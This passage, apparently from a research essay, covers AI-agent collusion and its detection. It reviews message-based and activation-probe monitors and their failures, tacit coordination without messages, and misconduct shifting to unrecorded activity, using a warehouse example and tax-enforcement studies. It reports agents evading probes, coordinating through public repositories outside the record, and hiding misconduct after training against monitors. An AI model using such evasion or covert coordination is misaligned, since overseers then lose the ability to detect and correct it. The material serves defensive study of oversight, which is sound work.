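The 5% also applies only to a detector that reads positions, although Mohsin and Rahman describe it as a ceiling on what the public record could reveal. Other detectors did better on the same conversations. A simple classifier based on word counts caught 20% of attempts, and a language model that judged the whole discussion caught 25%. Tone and hedging apparently carry some information that a list of positions leaves out. A 25% detection rate is still low, but it is well above the 6.6% exposure probability in the warehouse.

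Once the vote is in, a rule that flags any committee in which somebody voted for the target separated successful collusion from honest discussion almost perfectly. Catching colluders at that stage could be enough for deterrence. But the rule worked only because honest committees rarely chose the wrong option and the researchers already knew which option that was, which someone who needed a detector would not know. In code review, where honest boards sometimes approved flawed changes too, the same rule caught only 15% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate.

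### Detectors that read a model's internal state

Researchers can also look inside a language model by training a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise patterns in its activations, the internal numbers it produces as it writes. *Now You (Still) See Me* (2026) reported that probes found a clear signal in all five models trained to hide messages, before any training to evade detection. Earlier studies also reported probes that separated colluding groups from honest ones almost perfectly.

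Mohsin and Rahman found that in those earlier tests, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had. A probe could therefore get a perfect score by recognising the instruction, regardless of what the agent decided to do.

To separate the two, they added agents that received the same instruction and refused it. They then measured how often a detector scored a colluder higher than a refuser (this measure is called AUROC, and guessing gives 50%). A probe built to a published recipe scored 46%. A second published detector flags agents whose activations drift away from normal. In Mohsin and Rahman's reconstruction, it flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers, and 76% of agents that had coordinated for honest reasons.

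The researchers next trained a better probe, using refusers and other innocent agents as examples of what not to flag. It ranked colluders above refusers 100% of the time and caught 86% of attempts with a 1% false alarm rate, including most of those in which the colluders never argued their case in public. But when the researchers removed the secret instruction and the private messages from the agents' input and scored the same public messages again, the probe ranked colluders above refusers only 61% of the time. Most of its success had depended on the instruction, or on the note telling refusers that they had declined, being in the input.

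The researchers gave another set of agents identical instructions that let them choose whether to join the scheme, and trained a second probe to distinguish those that joined from those that refused. This probe couldn't rely on the instruction, because every agent had the same one. It still ranked colluders above refusers 73% of the time after the researchers removed the instruction. Removing text also gives a probe input unlike anything in its training, so both the 61% and the 73% may understate what the activations contain. But even the best version of the second probe caught only 45% of attempts at a 1% false alarm rate.

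The probes also responded to agents that the researchers had trained, rather than instructed, to collude. The first probe flagged every group that contained such agents, but it also flagged 21% to 28% of the innocent groups. The second flagged no innocent groups, but it caught only 14% of the guilty ones.

A probe that recognises instructions could be quite useful in the warehouse, because the owner can't read what a contractor tells its agents and wants to know about any order to invent deliveries. Detecting such an order would be evidence against the contractor who wrote it, but poor evidence against the agent, which might have refused. An owner who punished agents based on the probe would punish those that refused almost as readily as those that lied.

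The main obstacle to using probes is access. A probe needs every agent's activations, and contractors that rent a closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic don't have them. Colluders may also adapt. When the researchers told them that a monitor was reading their internal state and that they should try to evade it, the probe caught 55% of attempts, down from 87%. Resetting the alarm threshold recovered much of the loss, but agents trained against the probe, rather than just told to evade it, might do better.

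### Choosing alike without a message

People can often coordinate without communicating. If two people are offered a prize for naming the same number between 1 and 100, they will often both say 1, 50 or 100, because those numbers stand out. Economists call such choices focal points.

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 models on questions of this type that researchers had earlier put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They measured the chance that two randomly chosen players give the same answer. If *n* players answer and *m* of them choose a particular option, that option contributes

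*m*(*m* − 1)/(*n*(*n* − 1)),

and the total over all options is the coordination index. For the 30 Anthropic agents of which 18 gave their branch of the code the same name, that name alone contributes 0.35.

The models often coordinated at least as well as people, though they did worse on questions that depended on culture or a feel for numbers. Models from the same family agreed more than mixed groups did. More reasoning didn't help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate justification and then picked the first option in the list.

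Monitoring messages and cutting off private channels are both useless against this sort of coordination. Comparing behaviour across agents may reveal the similarity, but it can't distinguish colluders from honest copies that happen to think alike. The owner can make it harder for agents to converge by mixing models from different families and by showing each agent the six loading bays in a different order. An agent that falls back on the first option will then pick a different bay from its partners. The reordering doesn't hinder honest agents, because they know which bay the lorry used.

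Agents matching prices from a public list need to agree on only one number, but telling the same false story requires them to agree on several details. Suppose four copies each have to invent a bay, an arrival time and a pallet count. If all four agree on any given detail one time in eight, as in the earlier example of copies with a shared favourite, and the details are independent, they will agree on all three about one time in 512. This assumes sealed answers, since on a live log the later copies could repeat the first entry.

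Staying silent together is much easier than agreeing on the details of a false story. Each agent only has to decide whether to question another's claim, so agents that reason alike can protect each other. An auditor would find that none of them had objected, which is also what happens when a claimed delivery is real.

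## Does collusion move to what the record leaves out?

Agents that hide their messages, or that think alike, can keep lying about something the record covers. A coalition can also switch to lying about something nobody records, as the four warehouse agents did when they gave up phantom deliveries for false damage reports. An owner who sees phantom deliveries fall can't tell from that alone whether the coalition has stopped lying or switched to another lie.

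### A model with two routes

Suppose the coalition has time for one scheme a week. Phantom deliveries (route A) bring in $1,000 and carry an expected penalty of $200. False damage reports (route B) bring in $600 and carry an expected penalty of $300. The expected profit is $800 from A and $300 from B, so the coalition chooses A.

The owner then starts a shared record of deliveries, which raises the expected penalty on A to 9 and doesn't affect B. A is now worth only 1, so the coalition switches to B, which is worth 3. All its lying has moved, but its net gain has dropped from 8 to 3, so it has less reason to collude at all. If honest work would earn 5 in the same time, the agents would collude before the record starts and stop afterward.

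Small changes to the example give different results:

| Change | What happens | Displacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | The coalition moves from A to B | Complete |
| The penalty on A rises only to 6 | It stays with A and makes 4 | None, and the lying continues |
| Honest work would earn 5 | It stops lying | None |
| There are ten coalitions, and four could earn 5 honestly | Six move to B and four stop | Partial |
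| The coalition has time for both routes, and the penalty on A rises to 11 | It drops A and carries on with B as before | None |

Misconduct moves to what the record leaves out only if recorded and unrecorded misconduct compete for something scarce, such as the coalition's time or the amount of odd behaviour it can get away with. A coalition with time for both would already have been filing false damage reports before the record was introduced.

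The coalition's gain is a poor measure of the harm it does. A phantom delivery may cost the owner the same 10 that the coalition receives. But a false damage report that earns the coalition 6 could lead the owner to scrap sound goods, for a total loss of 25. If the coalition switches from phantom deliveries to such reports, its net gain falls from 8 to 3 while the owner's weekly loss rises from 10 to 25.

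Let *a* be the harm from one offence on route A and *b* the harm from one on route B. Let *r* be the displacement rate, meaning the number of extra offences on B for each offence that the record prevents on A. Ignoring the cost of the record itself, total harm falls only if

*r* × *b* < *a*.

With *a* = 10 and *b* = 25, the record does more harm than good once *r* exceeds 0.4.

### Firms that corrected one number and changed another

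Ecuador's tax authority cross-checked firms' old tax returns against other records, including customers' lists of purchases, credit card sales and customs data. In 2011 and 2012 it sent notices to almost 8,000 firms that had reported less revenue than those records showed. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) examines how the firms responded.

Only 11% to 19% of the firms sent notices filed an amended return, depending on the round. Some of the emails never arrived, but firms also had little to fear, because the tax authority could prosecute them only if it had delivered a notice by hand. Most firms lost nothing, even though the authority had compared the claims and identified who made them.

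When a notice stated the revenue figure from the other records, firms that raised their reported revenue did so by 93 cents for each dollar of the discrepancy. But across all the rounds, firms also raised their reported costs by 96 cents for each dollar of added revenue. The tax applies to profit, so taxable profit rose by only about

(1 − 0.96) × 0.93 = 0.037,

or 3.7 cents per dollar of discrepancy. Other firms' records covered only part of each firm's costs, and the authority would have needed a full audit to check the rest. The line that firms changed most often was "Other Administrative Costs".

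Some of the added costs may have been real. The authority was suspicious of firms with low profits relative to their revenue, so a firm that wanted to report little profit had a reason to look small by leaving out both revenue and costs. But Carrillo and colleagues conclude that at least some of the added costs were probably fake. Of the firms that raised their reported revenue, 38% had originally reported no revenue, and the added costs closely tracked the added revenue even when the sums reached hundreds of thousands of dollars.

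The notices brought in about $2 million in tax. If every firm in the last two rounds had accepted the authority's revenue figure and left its reported costs unchanged, those rounds would have brought in $193 million.

Showing firms the evidence gave them a target, and over a third of those that filed amendments matched the stated figure exactly. Withholding the figure didn't work better. In the first round, which gave no figure, firms corrected only 36 cents per dollar of discrepancy, though the comparison is rough because that round covered a different tax year and different firms. A warehouse owner who gets a contractor to withdraw a claim for forty pallets should therefore check the whole bill, since the contractor may have added repairs worth the same amount.

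### When the new route does more damage

In the two-route model, the coalition always loses when the owner makes the coalition's preferred route riskier. The owner can lose too, as *Can Enforcement Backfire?* (Yang, 2008) shows with a model of smuggling.

Suppose an importer owes duty of *V* and smuggles a share *s* of its goods. It saves *Vs*. Bribes and expected penalties cost it *cs*², so they grow faster than the amount it smuggles, and setting up the method costs a fixed amount *F*. Its net gain is

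*Vs* − *cs*² − *F*,

which is highest when *s* = *V*/(2*c*). The following numbers, in thousands of dollars, are invented for illustration, with *V* = 10.

| Method | *c* | *F* | Share smuggled | Importer's net gain | Duty lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small shipments, before the crackdown | 10 | 0 | 50% | 2.5 | 5 |
| Small shipments, after the crackdown | 20 | 0 | 25% | 1.25 | 2.5 |
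| Duty-free zone | 6.25 | 2 | 80% | 2 | 8 |

At first the importer prefers small shipments. The crackdown makes the duty-free zone more attractive, and once the importer has paid to set up there, smuggling is cheap, so the importer smuggles more than before. Its gain falls from $2,500 to $2,000, while the government's loss rises from $5,000 to $8,000.

A similar shift may have happened in the Philippines. The government required foreign inspectors to check goods from nine Asian countries and territories before shipment. Shipments worth less than $5,000 were exempt, so importers split up their goods or undervalued them. In 1990 the government cut the limit to $2,500 and then to $500. Yang compared these imports with imports from other countries, which needed no inspection.

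The share of imports arriving in shipments worth between $500 and $5,000 fell by 1.7 percentage points relative to the comparison group. The share going to export processing zones, where licensed manufacturers could import goods without duty or inspection, rose by 2.7 points. Yang could not reject the possibility that total avoidance stayed the same, but the estimate is consistent with anything from a fall of about 1.5 points to a rise of about 3.5. Some firms may also have moved into the zones legally.

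More imports moved to the zones when tariffs and import volumes were high, as the model predicts, because the savings then justify the set-up cost. This pattern suggests that importers were avoiding duty rather than the nuisance of inspection. A warehouse owner should therefore look for displacement first among the most valuable activities.

Yang estimates that the lower limit cost the government a net $36.8 million over 15 months. Much of this came from displacement, since the government lost $33.3 million in duty through the zones. But the extra inspections cost $28.0 million and recovered only $21.9 million in duty, so they would have lost money even without displacement.

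Inspection programmes as a whole look much more effective. Yang (2008), in *Integrity for Hire*, found that countries collected far more import duty after adopting them, while the growth of their other tax revenues changed little. The Philippine result comes from extending an existing programme to small shipments while another exemption remained open.

A private channel between agents is like the duty-free zone in that it may be hard to set up but is easy to use afterwards. An owner who starts reading the warehouse chat could push a coalition of agents to build such a channel and then use it for every later scheme.

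### Less theft and more jobs for relatives

Displacement can also be small enough for monitoring to remain worthwhile. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Officials in randomly selected villages learned before construction that government auditors would certainly check their project, while the other villages had about a 4% chance of an audit. Olken then sent engineers to dig up samples of the finished roads, estimate what the materials and labour had cost, and compare that estimate with the village's reported spending.

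In the villages that did not expect an audit, about 28% of the money for the roads was missing. The promise of an audit reduced this by about eight percentage points. Villages that auditors had not yet visited improved about as much as villages they had visited, so the threat itself seems to have deterred theft.

However, officials' relatives got more of the work in audited villages. The auditors checked the accounts and the construction site but not who had been hired. Relatives of village officials were 8 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road in audited villages than in others, and relatives of the project's head were 14 points more likely. Overall, 30% of households had such work.

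Olken calls this suggestive evidence that officials replaced one form of corruption with another. Two other findings fit favouritism better than the possibility that officials hired relatives they trusted to do a good job before the auditors came. Audits did not significantly increase hiring of other well-connected villagers, and officials' relatives were more likely to get the better-paid jobs. Even so, hiring a relative who does the work probably costs a village much less than missing stone.

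The remaining theft was also where it was hardest to check. Villages reported the prices of materials and labour almost exactly, and nearly all the missing money came from inflated quantities. Anyone can ask a supplier what gravel costs, but measuring how much gravel is in a road requires digging.

Olken also tried inviting hundreds of villagers to the meetings where officials explained their spending. The invitations reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points but had no measurable effect on missing materials. Materials made up most of the budget, but no individual owned them, whereas workers had their own pay to protect. Honest warehouse agents may likewise check only the entries that affect their own contractors' bills.

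### Why Chile's paper trail worked better

Value added tax (VAT) gives buyers and sellers opposing interests in a shared record. A firm pays tax on its sales minus its purchases, so it wants a receipt for the full price of what it buys, and that receipt is evidence of the seller's income. This stops working at the last sale, because an ordinary shopper gains nothing from a receipt.

Pomeranz (2015), in *No Taxation without Information*, tested the effect of audit warnings among more than 445,000 Chilean firms. The tax authority sent about 102,000 randomly selected firms a letter warning that they could be audited if it found irregularities. Over the next four months, the median VAT payment rose by 7.6%. A letter about the authority's website had no such effect, so the increase came from the warning and not just from getting official mail.

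After the warning, firms that sold both to consumers and to other firms were 1.33 percentage points more likely to report higher consumer sales than in the same month a year earlier. For sales to other firms, the increase was only 0.12 points, too small to distinguish from zero. An auditor can catch hidden sales to firms more easily, so if firms had been hiding as much of both, the warning should have prompted more corrections to those sales. Firms were probably already reporting them fairly honestly because of the paper trail.

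This shows that much of the remaining evasion occurs where the record stops, but not that the record caused it to move there. Shops may have been hiding consumer sales long before the VAT existed.

In a second experiment, Pomeranz worked with the tax authority on 5,600 small firms suspected of evasion, half of which received notice of a coming audit. Suppliers of the notified firms became about 4 percentage points more likely to declare more VAT than a year earlier, while the payments of the firms' customers did not change significantly. That fits the incentives, because a firm that expects an audit will insist on receipts for its purchases, and those receipts expose its suppliers. Only 27% of the firms were audited, partly because of a large earthquake, so the result covers fewer suppliers than planned. It also shows that the paper trail had to be backed by audits, since these firms had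 apparently been evading tax despite it.

Opposing interests could help in the warehouse too. If the owner requires a signature from a storage company that must pay for any missing pallets, that company will not want to sign for forty pallets that never arrived. The coalition would have to bribe it with more than the pallets are worth.

Wide coverage also helps. Pomeranz cites research by Kleven and colleagues (2011) that found little income tax evasion in Denmark, except on the small fraction of income that nobody else had reported to the government. In Ecuador, firms could offset a recorded number with costs that the record covered only partly. A Danish employee whose employer reports the whole salary has less opportunity to do that.

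#### Business records that many people can see

*Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* (Kleven, Kreiner and Saez, 2016) offers another reason why records work. A firm could in principle agree with its employees and trading partners to hide income from the government. But it needs accurate records to run its business, and many of these people see them. The agreement becomes harder to sustain as more people are involved, according to a VoxDev summary. This reasoning resembles Grimes's model of conspiracies, but here an insider who talks can also point to documents.

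Pomeranz's letters provide a partial test. Smaller firms responded more strongly, which suggests that they had been hiding more. But smaller firms also sell more to consumers. When Pomeranz took this into account, the effect of size shrank by about 40% on one measure and by roughly two thirds on another, where it was no longer statistically significant. So the lack of a paper trail on those sales may explain much of what looks like an effect of having fewer employees.

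Under the model, there is little protection against a coalition of four. The model also suggests that a contractor that replaces its 50 bookkeepers and drivers with 50 copies of one AI model may lose most of its potential whistleblowers. How much that matters depends on whether the agents object to what they see, as some did in the DeepMind run.

### How much of this applies to AI agents?

None of the experiments on AI agents described so far measured whether a shared record shifts misconduct to unrecorded activity. Doing so would require giving a coalition both a recorded and an unrecorded way to profit and counting the misconduct in each. In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' market experiment, the collusion score used the same market features that triggered fines, so it could have missed a shift to another form of collusion.

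Dineen and colleagues' paraphrasing test probably comes closest to showing whether collusion moves to what the record leaves out. Agents that could no longer signal through wording switched to signalling through meaning, but they scored points only by getting the secret across, so they had no honest alternative. Zeng and Rudzicz found that three of their four newer models lied more often when the observer couldn't check the record. This is relevant because an agent has to notice such differences in coverage before it can exploit them.

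Incidents show that agents can find other places to coordinate. Anderson describes a UK AI Security Institute test in which copies of Claude Mythos 5 coordinated across separate runs through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created. A record of the agents' official messages would not have included this coordination. OpenAI's agents also rebuilt their message board, but nobody had penalised them for using the first one, so they had no reason to move somewhere safer.

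People can also divide misconduct so that each recorded piece looks innocent. In a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a hacking group used Claude to split its work into harmless-looking tasks for separate agents. Philippine importers split their shipments for much the same reason. A shared record could help because an auditor who sees all the pieces has a better chance of recognising the plan than a monitor that checks one agent at a time.

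Baker and colleagues reported in 2025 that training against a monitored signal can also make misconduct less visible. Anderson expects something similar if developers simply add an AI grader to watch for collusion. An owner who uses the record to retrain agents should therefore keep some checks out of the training. Otherwise, a fall in recorded violations could mean either that the agents have become more honest or that they have just become better at avoiding the checks used in training.

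### An experiment that would measure displacement

Researchers could build the warehouse as a simulation. Ten agents would handle deliveries, and four would work for contractors that share their profits. The four could make money from phantom deliveries or false damage reports, but nobody would instruct them to lie. Their payoffs would come from the two-route model. They would have ordinary tools such as timesheets, purchase orders and a private chat, because real coalitions might find routes that the researchers didn't plan. The simulation would keep the true history of every pallet, hidden from the agents.

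Each run would be randomly assigned to one of five arms, all with the same fines for exposed lies and the same number of inspections.

| Arm | What the shared record covers | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No record | Nothing | Measures the usual amount of lying |
| Placebo | Room temperatures only | Shows whether merely having a record changes behaviour |
| Deliveries | Arrivals, with the evidence that could contradict them | Allows displacement to damage reports |
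| Deliveries and damage | Both kinds of claim | Shows whether wider coverage stops the lying or moves it again |
| Deliveries, no damage payments | Arrivals, in a warehouse that doesn't pay for repairs | Shows how much lying stops when the main alternative is gone |

The researchers would take all the outcomes from the true history instead of from whatever the record happened to catch:

- false claims of each kind, and how many agents supported each one
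- the coalition's profit after fines
- losses to the owner and to the six outsiders
- honest work completed, and honest agents wrongly accused
- how all of these change between early and late rounds

Suppose 100 runs in the placebo arm produce 400 phantom deliveries and 100 false damage reports, while 100 runs in the deliveries arm produce 100 and 250. The displacement rate is then

*r* = (250 − 100)/(400 − 100) = 0.5.

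The total number of lies has fallen from 500 to 350. But if a phantom delivery costs the owner $1,000 and a false damage report costs $2,500, the owner has saved $300,000 on phantom deliveries and lost $375,000 to additional false damage reports, a net loss of $75,000. In an experiment that counted only phantom deliveries, or even all lies, this would look like a success.

The runs would have to be long enough for a coalition to gain more from a new route than it gave up to set one up, or the experiment would miss the kind of displacement that Yang describes. Some additional runs should include instructions for the four agents to collude. If even these coalitions never exploit damage reports, the lack of displacement in the main runs may only mean that the agents lack the skill to exploit them.

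The timing of inspections is worth testing separately. *Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation* describes a campaign against the sale of an endangered fish, in which researchers used mystery shoppers to find hidden sales. Random inspections worked much better than inspections on a predictable schedule. More frequent inspections backfired because vendors learned faster how to cheat. Half the simulated warehouses could therefore have inspections at fixed times and half at random times, with the frequency varied separately.

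A company with many warehouses could run a simpler version on real work by introducing the record at randomly chosen sites first. Olken assigned audits to whole subdistricts because officials in neighbouring villages might hear about them, and a company should likewise assign sites that share contractors to the same group. It would also need to check a random sample of damage reports at every site. It would need to check about 1,140 reports in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4% in the share of reports that are false. If false reports cluster at particular sites, it would need to check more.
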